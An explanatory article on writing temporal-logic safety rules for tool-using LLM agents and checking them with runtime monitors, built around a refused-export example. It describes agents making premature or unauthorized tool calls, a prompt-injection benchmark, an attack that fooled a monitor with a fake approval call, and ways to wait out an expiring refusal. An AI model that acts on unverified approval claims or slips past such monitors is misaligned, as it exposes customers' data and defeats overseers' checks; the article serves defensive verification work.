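# Specifying and monitoring temporal safety properties in conversational AI agents

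## Why some safety rules concern a whole conversation

A temporal safety property is a rule about the order of events, such as "do not ship the goods before the payment clears" or "do not delete a file unless its owner has agreed". Computer scientists have studied such rules since the 1970s, at first for operating systems and other software that runs without stopping. They write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until", and they build programs that check a running system against them. Researchers now apply the same methods to conversational AI agents.

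An agent here is a large language model connected to software tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a reasoning engine that selects and sequences tool calls. A tool call is a structured request for the surrounding software to do something, such as look up an order, issue a refund or send a file. It consists of a function name and its arguments. Much of this work concentrates on tool calls because an agent can correct a wrong sentence in its next message but often cannot undo a payment or a deletion.

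### A refused export

Suppose the operator of a company's support agent wants it to follow a rule that once it has refused a request, it must keep refusing until someone entitled to approve the request does so. In turn 1, a user asks the agent to export another customer's records, and the agent refuses. Turn 2 is about something unrelated, and in turn 3 the user writes that a manager has approved the export. In turn 4, the agent exports the records. We'll call this the violating conversation.

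The compliant conversation has an identical first three turns. In turn 4, the company's approval system approves this export. The agent exports the records in turn 5 and again in turn 6. Both exports comply with the rule as worded, because the approval lifted the refusal and nobody has refused the request since. An operator who wants a fresh approval for every export has to write a stricter rule.

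Now suppose the company installs a filter that receives one message or tool call at a time and either passes or blocks it. Everything in the violating conversation also occurs in the compliant one, including the export call, which has the same function name and customer number in both. The filter must treat identical messages and calls alike, so it cannot stop the violating conversation without blocking something the compliant one needs. Better training would not help, because the difference between the two conversations is not in any single message.

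In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) constructed four such cases. The rules were to issue a refund only after a policy check, to leave a file unchanged after an anti-money-laundering check, to make at most two transfers, and to ask for reconfirmation before sending anything after reading untrusted content. For each rule, they built a trace that violates it even though every call in the trace also occurs in a compliant one. A guard without memory therefore misses all four violations, while their history-based checker catches them. The cases show that checking each call in isolation can't enforce these rules, but they don't measure how often this matters in practice.

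*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often this happens. The researchers ran five open Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, through simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, with a policy checker between the agent and its tools. The checker blocked 1,702 calls. Of these, 411 were acceptable in the current state of the database but came too early, mostly because the agent had not yet authenticated the customer or read the record it was about to change. In a second, overlapping count, 572 calls lacked the necessary authority, including 338 changes that the customer had never confirmed. The figure of 411 is somewhat high, since 164 of those calls broke no rules except two that the researchers had made stricter than the benchmark's own policy. Stronger models would presumably produce different numbers.

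Checking only the final result can also miss steps taken in the wrong order. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded customer-service runs that a benchmark had scored as successes because the database ended in the right state. In 46% of the telecom runs that the model o4-mini had passed, it had acted before looking up the customer's data usage.

Some rules depend on which object a step applies to, as well as on the order of the steps. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. The agent estimates the camera's own motion and feeds the estimate into the next tool without first validating it, as it should. A later validation passes, but it checks the finished output rather than the estimate. Similarly, under the export rule, an approval to export one customer's records should not lift the refusal to export another's.

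### Traces, propositions and monitors

To tell the two export conversations apart, a checker needs a record of what has happened. This record, called a trace, is the sequence of events or turns in the conversation as the checker receives it. Researchers differ on what a trace should include. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) includes user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, but not the model's internal reasoning. Xiao and colleagues give a position only to the agent's own actions and attach a tool's reply to the call that produced it. The choice affects any rule about the "next" event, because "next" means the next position in the trace. In the export example, each turn is one position.

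An atomic proposition is a yes-or-no fact about one position. The export rule uses three, all about the same request: *refuse* (the agent declines it here), *authorize* (an entitled source approves it here) and *perform* (the agent carries it out here). A component called the labeller reads the messages and tool calls and decides which propositions are true at each position. With curly brackets around the propositions that hold in each turn, the conversations become

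violating: {refuse}, { }, { }, {perform}

compliant: {refuse}, { }, { }, {authorize}, {perform}, {perform}

Turn 3 is empty in both. The user mentions an approval but is not entitled to give one. Sankar and colleagues' checker follows the same principle: it looks for approvals in trusted records and ignores statements that approval was given.

A monitor is a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports whether a rule is violated, satisfied or still undecided. For the export rule it needs one bit of memory, which is set while the request is under a standing refusal. The monitor sets the bit at *refuse*, clears it at *authorize*, and reports a violation if *perform* occurs while the bit is set. On the violating trace it sets the bit in turn 1 and reports a violation in turn 4. On the compliant trace it clears the bit in turn 4 and reports no violation for the two exports.

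Any programmer could add one bit of memory to a filter by hand. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that some existing rule engines for agents keep state, and that with enough custom code their rules can check a finite history. They object that developers have to rewrite each policy in ordinary code for each application, which makes it hard for others to audit or reuse. The main argument for temporal logic is therefore that developers can state a rule once, with an exact meaning, and derive the checking program from it.

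A company might instead give the whole transcript to a second language model and ask whether the agent kept the rule. That judge has the history, so the argument against single-message filters does not apply to it. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) tested how well language models do this with artificial traces. The simplest question was whether some event A occurs and some event B occurs after it, with a gap of 1 to 1,000 steps between them. Smaller models became less accurate at a gap of about ten steps and fell to nearly random answers as the gap grew. The frontier models tested stayed accurate on the simple question but showed a similar decline when the rule combined several temporal conditions. Newer models may well stay accurate over longer gaps. The export monitor keeps its bit however long the gap, but it still depends on a labeller, which may itself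 be a language model.

The trace must also record approvals, or the monitor can't tell the two export conversations apart. Kekatos and colleagues had this problem when they replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Their rules had the form "a risky action requires an earlier approval", but the AgentDojo traces contain no approvals, so the monitor flagged every action of a risky type. It flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs. The researchers note that a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same results.

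A monitor can also misclassify a tool call as an approval. Another collection, STAC, contains only recordings of attacks. In one of them, the agent called *search_db*, *read*, *confirm_for_deletion* and *delete*. The monitor missed the attack because it counted *confirm_for_deletion* as an approval, although that call was part of the attack.

An enforcer is a monitor that can also block, delay or replace what the agent is about to do, so it must receive each action before that action takes effect. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for detecting attacks spread over several turns, holds the model's reply in a private buffer and releases it only if the dialogue, including that reply, matches no forbidden pattern. For the export rule, an enforcer would intercept the call in turn 4 of the violating conversation, and the records would not be exported.

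### Before, during and after the conversation

Engineers can check a rule at three different times. Before deployment, they can try to prove that no possible run of a system breaks it. Such a proof needs a description of the system's states and of every step it can take between them, and nobody has such a description of a large language model that is both accurate and small enough to use. Dantas and colleagues name inaccurate formal models as one weak point of the whole approach. Engineers can still examine the rules themselves in advance. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, test whether all the rules in a library can hold at the same time and report those that conflict.

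After the conversation, an auditor can read the finished log. Alamdari and colleagues point out that any monitor can also serve as an auditor by checking the first turn, then the first two turns, and so on to the end of the log. An audit of the violating conversation would find the breach in turn 4, too late to prevent the disclosure of the records but in time to tell the customer.

Live monitoring falls in between, with the conversation unfinished and the next turn unknown. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and judge runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents. In one study of household agents, it cut unsafe actions by 65.37%. However, they note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. They also give seven of their review's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies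 in narrow domains.

Alamdari and colleagues also mention research on "monitorability", which is whether overseers can rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal misbehaviour. That is a different question from whether a trace of events shows that an agent broke a rule.

### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes between safety and liveness properties of computer programs. A safety property states that something will not happen, so it can be broken at a definite moment. A liveness property states that something must happen, so it is broken only if that thing never happens. According to Lamport's later note on the paper, both terms came from Petri nets, a way of modelling concurrent processes, where they have other meanings.

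In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed using a logic of time to reason about programs. He was interested in systems such as operating systems, for which halting is abnormal and correct behaviour means responding properly to each request. A support agent is more like an operating system than like a program that computes one answer and stops. Pnueli's logic had a single temporal operator, "forever". *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991) recounts how later logics added "next", "until" and "since".

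The export rule is a safety property. An example of a liveness property is the rule that whenever the agent refuses a request, it eventually tells the user how to appeal. If ten turns pass after a refusal and the agent hasn't explained how to appeal, it hasn't broken this rule, because it may still explain in the eleventh.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a property P as a set of infinite traces, namely those that keep the rule. P is a safety property if every trace σ outside P has some finite beginning, σ₁…σᵢ, that no continuation β can bring back into P:

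if σ ∉ P, then for some i and every β, σ₁…σᵢβ ∉ P

Researchers call such a beginning a bad prefix. The four turns of the violating conversation form one. An approval in turn 5, an apology, or deletion of the exported file would not repair it, because the trace will always contain an export made while a refusal was in effect. The first three turns alone are not a bad prefix, because the compliant conversation begins with the same three turns.

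P is a liveness property if every finite trace α, whatever it contains, has some continuation β that satisfies the rule:

for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P

A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so a monitor can never detect a violation of it from an unfinished conversation.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Rules written in ordinary language often combine the two. Taken literally, "Refuse the export until a manager approves it" forbids an export before the approval and also requires that the approval eventually come. An operator who writes this almost certainly means only the prohibition.

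An enforcer can uphold a safety property by checking at each step whether the next action would turn the trace so far into a bad prefix. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, makes this check using policies that describe the allowable sequences of tool calls. It permits a call only if the history plus that call is the beginning of an allowable sequence.

Liveness rules need different handling because conversations end, whereas Alpern and Schneider's traces are infinite. (They treat a program that stops as repeating its last state forever.) Xiao and colleagues keep a liveness rule pending until the session ends, where a session is the stretch of history over which a monitor keeps its memory. They then remind the agent of any required action it has not taken, and record a failure if it still does not act.

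## Writing "once refused, stay refused" as a formula

To write the export rule as a formula, a developer combines the propositions *refuse*, *authorize* and *perform* with logical and temporal operators. The logical operators are ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then"). A → B is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true in every turn where A is false. Temporal operators refer to earlier or later turns.

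### The operators

In the table, A and B stand for any formulas, and "now" is the turn at which we evaluate the formula. The definitions are for finite traces and follow *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a computer game whose players cast spells by making temporal formulas true. The definition of weak-until instead comes from *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue of common rule shapes.

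| Operator | True now if |
|---|---|
| next A | there is a next turn, and A is true in it |
| eventually A | A is true now or in some later turn |
| always A | A is true now and in every later turn |
| A until B | B is true now or in some later turn, and A is true in every turn from now up to but not including that one |
| A weak-until B | A until B is true, or A is true now and in every later turn |
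| previous A | there is a previous turn, and A is true in it |
| once A | A is true now or was true in some earlier turn |
| historically A | A is true now and was true in every earlier turn |
| A since B | B is true now or was true in some earlier turn, and A is true in every turn after that one, up to and including now |

Researchers call the logic with the future operators linear temporal logic, or LTL. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true in turn 1, so most rules begin with "always" to cover later turns too.

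### Two versions of the rule

With future operators, the export rule is

always(refuse → (¬perform weak-until authorize))

The formula means that whenever the agent refuses the request, it does not carry the request out before an authorization. The rule needs the weak form of "until" because the ordinary form would also require an authorization to come eventually.

With past operators, the rule is

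always(perform → ¬(¬authorize since refuse))

The formula means that the agent may carry out the request only if an authorization has followed every earlier refusal. The part in brackets, ¬authorize since refuse, defines a standing refusal, which we abbreviate to *standing*. The next table evaluates both versions turn by turn, without the outer "always".

| Conversation | Turn | Propositions | Future version | *standing* | Past version |
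|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 1 | refuse | **false** | true | true |
| | 2 | none | true | true | true |
| | 3 | none | true | true | true |
| | 4 | perform | true | true | **false** |
| Compliant | 1 | refuse | true | true | true |
| | 2 | none | true | true | true |
| | 3 | none | true | true | true |
| | 4 | authorize | true | false | true |
| | 5 | perform | true | false | true |
| | 6 | perform | true | false | true |

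Both versions reject the violating conversation and accept the compliant one, but they place the failure in different turns. The future version is false in turn 1, when the refusal occurs, because the later export breaks the condition attached to the refusal, though nobody could have known that yet. The past version is false in turn 4, when the export happens, and its value in any turn depends only on that turn and earlier ones. The *standing* column matches the single bit of memory the export monitor keeps.

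### A refusal and an approval in the same turn

The two versions are not quite equivalent. Suppose a turn contains several messages, and the company's approval arrives while the agent is writing its refusal. The agent exports the records in the next turn:

{refuse, authorize}, {perform}

The future version allows this export because "¬perform until authorize" restricts only the turns before the authorization, and there are none. The past version forbids it because only an approval in a turn after the refusal can make "¬authorize since refuse" false. The approval in turn 1 doesn't count, so the refusal still stands in turn 2.

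A developer can change either version to match the other. In the past version, replacing *refuse* with (refuse ∧ ¬authorize) lets the approval win. To let the refusal win in the future version, the developer starts the weak-until one turn after the refusal and separately forbids an export in the refusal's own turn. The entry in *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* for "P is absent after Q until R" corresponds to

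always((refuse ∧ ¬authorize) → (¬perform weak-until authorize))

The extra ¬authorize doesn't change the formula's truth value, since the weak-until is already true when the approval comes in the same turn. It does make the intended treatment of that case explicit to the reader.

Giving the refusal precedence is the more cautious choice, though it occasionally requires a second approval. Neither choice is right for every conversation, because the set {refuse, authorize} doesn't record which event came first. Giving each message and tool call its own position in the trace would mostly remove the problem.

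### What else "stay refused" could mean

An operator who writes "once refused, stay refused unless authorized" might have any of several rules in mind. To compare them, let the compliant conversation run for two more turns. In turn 7 the same user asks for the export again and the agent refuses. In turn 8 a colleague of that user asks for the same records, and the agent exports them without a new approval. The trace is now

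{refuse}, { }, { }, {authorize}, {perform}, {perform}, {refuse}, {perform}

Every variant below has the form always(perform → condition), and the last two columns list the turns in which an export breaks it.

| Variant | Condition for an export | Violating conversation | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running rule | ¬standing | 4 | 8 |
| Absolute refusal | ¬(once refuse) | 4 | 5, 6, 8 |
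| Standing authorization | once refuse → once authorize | 4 | none |
| Authorization for one use | ¬standing ∧ ¬spent | 4 | 6, 8 |
| Refusal that expires | ¬recent | none | 8 |
| Refusal tied to request x and user u | ¬(¬authorize(x,u) since refuse(x,u)) | 4 | none |

*Absolute refusal* has no exception, so the approval in turn 4 changes nothing. This suits rules based on a fact that won't change during the conversation. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that turns company manuals into temporal rules for agents, gives the example of a travel policy that forbids flights under 500 km. Once a check has returned a shorter distance for a route, the formula forbids every later flight booking on that route. But a refusal is more often a judgement made with incomplete information, so the operator has to say whether "stay refused" means an absolute refusal.

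Under a *standing authorization*, one approval lasts for the rest of the session. The approval in turn 4 still holds after the new refusal in turn 7, and an approval given before the first refusal would also count. The sentence "do not export refused records unless a manager has approved it" fits this formula fairly well, because "has approved" leaves the time of approval open. An operator who wants a new refusal to cancel an old approval needs the running rule.

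An *authorization for one use* is gone after one export. The table's abbreviation *spent* stands for

¬authorize ∧ previous(¬authorize since (perform ∧ once refuse))

which is true if the agent has already carried out the request at some point after a refusal and no approval has come since. The export in turn 5 uses up the approval, so the one in turn 6 is a breach. "A manager must approve the export" could mean this or the running rule. It is also unclear whether two approvals in a row should permit two exports. Under this formula they permit one. Letting approvals accumulate without limit would require counting them, which these operators can't do.

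A *refusal that expires* binds the agent for a limited time. Here it lasts for its own turn and the next two, and *recent* stands for

refuse ∨ (¬authorize ∧ previous(refuse ∨ (¬authorize ∧ previous refuse)))

This variant accepts the violating conversation. The user's unrelated message in turn 2 and unsupported claim of approval in turn 3 use up the window, so the agent may export in turn 4. Anyone who knows the limit can wait it out by sending two irrelevant messages. A limit of 24 hours would be harder to exploit, but counting turns cannot express it. The developer would need either a logic that includes clock time or a proposition such as *expired*, which the surrounding software makes true when a timer runs out. Someone would then have to decide whether a repeated refusal restarts the timer, as it does in the formula above.

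The last variant keeps a separate record for each *request and user*. It permits the export in turn 8 because the agent never refused the colleague. That may be correct, if the colleague has rights that the first user lacks, or it may be a loophole that lets a refused user get the export through a friend. Without u in the formula, refusing one user blocks everyone. A similar question is whether asking for half of the customer's records is the same request as asking for all of them. Anand and colleagues show that ignoring such details causes an agent's actions to be both wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked. In their travel example, each pair of cities has its own propositions. Otherwise, a distance check for Toronto to Chicago would unlock bookings for Toronto to Montreal, and one short route would ban flights on all the others.

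The phrase "unless authorized" also doesn't specify who can give the authorization. The formulas don't either, because each treats *authorize* as a single yes-or-no proposition. The definition of *authorize* has to specify whose approval counts, and a company with several kinds of approver may want a separate proposition for each.

### Errors people make

Someone who has chosen the right rule can still write the wrong formula for it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misread and miswrite LTL in *Little Tricky Logic*. Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to the logic. They first collected likely misunderstandings from 90 students, then tested 57 students, 29 researchers with prior exposure to LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

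Writing formulas was harder than reading them. The 57 students got 47% of their answers wrong when translating English into LTL and 23% when translating LTL into English. The error rates were 28% and 15% for the researchers, and 47% and 24% for the 11 students. The questions were about lights on a panel or parts of a locomotive, and participants had no tool to check what their answers meant, so developers who have such a tool may do better. However, the sentences were shorter than a real policy.

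Several of the common mistakes would do real damage to the export rule. The most frequent was leaving out an "always", which happened at least once on every writing question in every round. Without its outer "always", the future version becomes

refuse → (¬perform weak-until authorize)

This formula checks for a refusal only in turn 1, so an agent that first refuses in turn 2 may export the records in turn 3. Participants also added operators that did not belong. In "(always ¬perform) weak-until authorize", for example, the inner "always" covers every later turn, including those after the approval. This turns the running rule into an absolute refusal, except when the approval comes in the same turn as the refusal.

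Others confused "until" with its weak form. When the 57 students translated formulas into English, 26 of their answers showed this confusion. A rarer mistake was to think that "A until B" requires A to become false when B becomes true. Someone who believed this would read "¬perform until authorize" as an obligation to export the records in the same turn the approval arrives.

### Errors language models make

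Developers can ask a language model to write the formula. A survey by Dantas and colleagues reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the intended meaning. These figures come from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, not temporal logic. PDDL is a language for stating a planning problem's objects, starting conditions and goal. A program compared each result with a reference answer. GPT-4o, given no examples, wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time and PDDL with the intended meaning 24.8% of the time, and the best model trained for the task reached 34.2%.

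Dantas and colleagues find a similar gap for LTL but give no single rate. Leading models write grammatical formulas more than 90% of the time, but a smaller share of those formulas have the right meaning. The survey's warning also applies to the export rule. A checker that uses a wrong formula can report no violation while the agent does what the policy forbids.

Early results were poor. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *nl2spec*, asked five experts for sentences they expected a model to get wrong. Codex translated 44.4% of the resulting 36 sentences correctly at the first attempt. The nl2spec tool also showed which fragment of a sentence had produced which part of the formula, so that a user could correct one fragment instead of rewriting everything. Past operators were even harder. Cohen and Peled, in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*,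 rewrote 30 of those sentences in the past tense. GPT-3.5 got 10% right when its instructions explained the operators but gave no example translations, and it mixed up past and future operators. Training it on 570 examples raised this to 30%. Cohen and Peled suggest that past operators are harder because the literature covers them less. These models are long out of date, but that reason may still apply to some extent.

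*LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses small open models that a company can run on its own computers. It restricts their output to grammatical formulas and supplies similar worked examples with each request. The best setup translated 78.6% of 70 requirements correctly. On the 36 sentences from *nl2spec* it scored 75.0%, but some of the supplied examples had the same structure as the test sentences, and without those the score fell to 50.0%. Accepting other plausible readings of a sentence raised that to 63.9%, so part of the measured error was ambiguity in the English. For example, for "After p, always q", the expected formula required q from the same turn as p, while the model's formula required it from the next turn. The two versions of the export rule differ in the same way.

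Larger and newer models do better, at least on some requirements. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents and judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on the first attempt 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. Current models may well score higher. By contrast, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that its purpose-built system wrote grammatical formulas 93.7% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 27.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet given five examples. The models and test sentences differ too much between these studies for any one number to represent translation accuracy in general.

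The kinds of error are more useful to someone writing a refusal rule. Newcomb and Ochoa's models did worst on a requirement that allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of their first attempts at it were correct. A typical wrong formula permitted the override when neither condition held but didn't forbid it when one did, which was the point of the requirement. The equivalent mistake for the export rule would be "always(authorize → permitted)", which is true throughout the violating conversation because no approval ever occurs there.

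The next worst, at 27%, was a requirement that only the person who started a call may talk while others may only listen. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. "Refused unless someone entitled approves it" combines an exception with a role, so it is probably harder to write as a formula than it looks. However, all six models were correct every time on a requirement to keep retrying a failed connection until one of several things happened. A policy author could therefore write "after a refusal, do not export until an approval is recorded" instead of "no refused exports, except with approval".

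### Testing a formula with example traces

A person who can't read temporal logic can still say whether a particular conversation should count as a breach, so an operator can help check a formula by judging example traces. The developer writes some short traces, the operator marks each as acceptable or not, and a program checks whether the acceptable traces, and only those, satisfy the formula. Greenman and colleagues thought their participants might have avoided some errors if the questions had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that does not.

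The violating and compliant conversations are not enough to test a formula. Four of the five wrong formulas below give the right verdict on both, and the fifth, which has an extra "always", gives the wrong verdict on the compliant conversation. Each trace in the table exposes the mistake listed beside it.

| Trace | Correct verdict | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| {refuse}, { } | acceptable | ordinary "until" in place of weak-until |
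| { }, {refuse}, {perform} | breach | missing outer "always" |
| {refuse}, {authorize}, {perform} | acceptable | extra "always" before ¬perform |
| {perform} | acceptable | "¬perform weak-until authorize" alone, which demands approval even without a refusal |
| {refuse}, {authorize}, {refuse}, {perform} | breach | "once authorize", which lets an old approval override a new refusal |

The violating conversation does not reveal the missing "always" because its refusal is in turn 1. Adding one empty turn at the start reveals the error.

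Anand and colleagues automate this kind of testing. One language model translates the manual into formulas. Another reads the same manual, writes test traces and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program then lists the traces on which formula and label disagree. The translating model can revise the formula or contest the label with an argument from the manual, and a third model settles any remaining disagreements. The researchers used Claude Opus 5 for this work. When they used weaker models instead, the guarded agents followed the manuals less well. They note that agreement is evidence for a formula but does not prove it correct. The models all read the same manual and could misread it in the same way, in which case every test would pass.

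Checking a set of rules for contradictions can also reveal a mistranslation. Andresel and colleagues gave their system three requirements: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. These conflict even when translated correctly, but the system had mistranslated the second as "no request is ever made", and the explanation of the conflict pointed to that formula. However, this method works only when the rules contradict each other. It would usually miss an export rule that lacks its outer "always", because a rule that is too weak rarely contradicts anything.

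If a developer has two candidate formulas and can't tell which one the operator means, a program can search for a trace that satisfies only one of them. The operator's label for that trace then rules out one formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a search in two stages. The program first tries all traces up to a certain length, shortest first, and stops if it finds one that distinguishes the formulas. If it finds none, it converts each formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a trace and accepts or rejects it. It then combines the two automata into one that accepts exactly the traces on which they disagree. If the combined automaton accepts nothing, the formulas are equivalent and the developer can use either.

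For the future and past versions of the export rule, the shortest such trace is {refuse, authorize, perform}, in which the agent refuses, receives approval and exports in a single turn. An operator may find that hard to judge. The program can restrict its search to traces that could really occur, and if we rule out refusing and exporting in the same turn, the shortest becomes {refuse, authorize}, {perform}. The developer can then ask the operator in plain language whether an approval that arrives while the agent is still writing its refusal allows it to export the records in the next turn.

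## What different temporal logics can express

"Until", "since" and the other operators introduced so far cannot express some rules, even when a company knows exactly which conversations it wants to forbid. Logicians have extended these operators in several ways. For each kind of rule, the table gives the weakest logic discussed below that can express it.

| Kind of rule | Example | Weakest logic |
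|---|---|---|
| Order | Identify the customer before disclosing a balance | LTL |
| Ending | Give a way to reach a human in the last turn | LTL on finite traces (LTLf) |
| History | Do not export while a refusal stands | LTL, sometimes much shorter with past operators |
| Bounded count | Reset a password at most twice | LTL |
| Every second turn | Disclose being an AI in turns 1, 3, 5 and so on | Regular expressions |
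| Deadline | Have a human review each flagged message within 30 minutes | Metric temporal logic |
| Particular people or objects | Get approval from two different managers | First-order temporal logic |
| Total or rate | Refund a customer at most €500 in 24 hours | Metric first-order temporal logic with aggregation |
| Probability | Leak personal data with a chance below 1 in 10,000 | Probabilistic logic |
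| Agreement between conversations | Answer paraphrases of a request alike | A logic of hyperproperties |
| Knowledge of one agent | Act only on approvals that have arrived | A logic of causal order |

### Order, endings and history

Plain LTL is enough to express rules about order. For example, "¬disclose weak-until identify" forbids the agent from disclosing a balance before it has identified the customer.

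LTLf has the same syntax but applies to traces that end. This allows rules about the last turn, which is the only turn where "¬next true" holds ("true" stands for a formula that holds everywhere). The rule that the last turn must include a way to reach a human is therefore

eventually(contact ∧ ¬next true)

No turn of an infinite trace satisfies this. Other formulas also change meaning when the trace is finite. "Always eventually contact" requires contact details to appear infinitely often on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it requires only that the last turn contain them.

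Past operators don't increase the number of rules a developer can express. Gabbay found a method for translating any LTL formula with past operators into one with only future operators. As Markey (2004), in *Past is for Free*, explains, the two formulas have the same truth value at the start of every trace. Adapted to the export example, one of Markey's pairs is

always(perform → once authorize)

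¬(¬authorize until (perform ∧ ¬authorize))

Both formulas are true in turn 1 of the trace {authorize}, {perform}. In turn 2, the first is still true because the approval is in the past, but the second is false because it doesn't cover earlier turns. This difference doesn't affect a rule evaluated in turn 1, but a developer who replaces the original formula with its translation inside a larger formula may change the larger formula's meaning.

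The translation can also make a formula much longer. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen (2002) proved this in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past*, using a rule restated here for conversations. Suppose each turn contains one request, and the labeller records *n* yes-or-no facts about it, such as whether it concerns another customer. The rule requires any request that matches the first one on all *n* facts to get the same decision. With past operators, the formula compares each fact with its value in turn 1, so its length grows in proportion to *n*.

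Now suppose φ expresses the same rule using only future operators. Whether φ holds at a turn then depends only on that turn and later ones, so "always φ" applies the rule as if each turn were the first. It therefore requires that any two requests with the same facts get the same decision. Etessami, Vardi and Wilke had already shown that formulas for this stronger rule must grow at least in proportion to 2ⁿ. "Always φ" is only one operator longer than φ, so φ must grow that fast too. With 20 facts, 2ⁿ is more than a million. Markey returned to the result in *Temporal Logic with Past is Exponentially More Succinct* (2003).

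Future operators can have the same advantage over past ones. *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2023) compares future-only formulas, evaluated at the first turn of a finite trace, with past-only formulas, evaluated at the last. Both kinds can express the same rules, and either can be exponentially shorter, depending on the rule. Reversing a trace turns "since" into "until", so every example where one kind is shorter gives an example where the other is.

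Artale and colleagues showed that safety properties written in the past form, "always (past formula)", can be exponentially shorter than in the standard future-only form. They left open whether the future-only form can also be exponentially shorter than the past form. The past version of the export rule has the past form, but with three propositions it is about as long as the future version.

Laroussinie and colleagues also studied an operator, "from now on", that discards everything before the current turn. A company could use it to cancel old approvals when a conversation passes to a new agent:

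always(handover → from-now-on always(perform → once authorize))

Without "from now on", an approval given before the handover would still count. This operator adds no expressive power either, but it can shorten some formulas exponentially compared with LTL that already has past operators. In this case "since" does the job almost as briefly:

always((perform ∧ once handover) → (¬handover since authorize))

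### Counting

LTL can count up to a fixed limit. The rule that the agent may reset a password at most twice forbids a reset followed by a second and then a third:

¬eventually(reset ∧ next eventually(reset ∧ next eventually reset))

A limit of 100 would need 101 copies of *reset* in the formula. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by keeping a counter outside it. Their proposition "the number of calls to this tool is at most N" is true or false at each position, so the formula stays short however high the limit is.

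Wolper (1983) proved in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* that LTL cannot express a rule that applies in every second turn. For example, it cannot express the rule that an agent must disclose that it is an AI in turns 1, 3, 5 and so on, and may do so in other turns. An obvious formula, which requires disclosure in turn 1 and then alternates between forbidding and requiring it, wrongly rejects an agent that discloses in every turn.

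Wolper's proof shows that no LTL formula is equivalent to the rule. It uses infinite traces in which the agent omits the disclosure on exactly one turn. A formula with *n* "next" operators has the same truth value on all such traces with more than *n* disclosures before the omission. In these traces, moving the omission from an even turn to the following odd turn breaks the rule but doesn't change the formula's value.

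A regular expression can express the rule by repeating the pattern "disclosure, anything". Alternatively, the labeller can supply a proposition *odd* that is true in every other turn, so the rule becomes "always(odd → disclose)".

Cohen, Perrin and Pin (1993), in *On the Expressive Power of Temporal Logic*, determined exactly which rules about finite traces LTL can express. Two pieces of a trace belong to the same group if swapping one for the other never changes the verdict. LTL can express a rule if and only if there are finitely many such groups and repeating any piece eventually stops changing its effect (the rule's "syntactic semigroup" is finite and aperiodic). The disclosure rule fails the second condition, because each extra turn switches between odd and even, however many turns came before. "Never carry out more exports than there have been approvals" fails the first, because each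 additional approval has a new effect, which makes the number of groups infinite. A regular expression can't state that rule either, so the count has to come from outside the formula or from a stronger logic.

### Deadlines

Metric temporal logic attaches a time limit to each operator. "Eventually[≤30 min] A", for example, means that A becomes true within the next 30 minutes. The rule about flagged messages becomes

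always(flag → eventually[≤30 min] review)

The 30-minute limit makes this rule a safety property rather than a liveness property, because a message left unreviewed for 30 minutes permanently violates it.

The export rule can have a time limit on the refusal or on the approval. If a refusal lapses after 24 hours, the rule is

always(perform → ¬(¬authorize since[≤24 h] refuse))

If an approval lapses after 15 minutes, it is

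always((perform ∧ once refuse) → (¬refuse since[≤15 min] (authorize ∧ ¬refuse)))

Suppose the agent in the compliant conversation refuses at 9:00, receives the approval at 10:00, and exports at 10:05 and 10:20. The first formula allows both exports, while the second rejects the one at 10:20. In the violating conversation, the first formula rejects an export at 9:30 but allows one after 9:00 the next day.

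Developers sometimes count steps instead of minutes. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, describes an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent may attempt a destructive repair only if the repair was approved at most six steps earlier and a checkpoint was saved at most three steps earlier. LTL can express such limits by nesting the "previous" operator, so metric operators only make the formula shorter.

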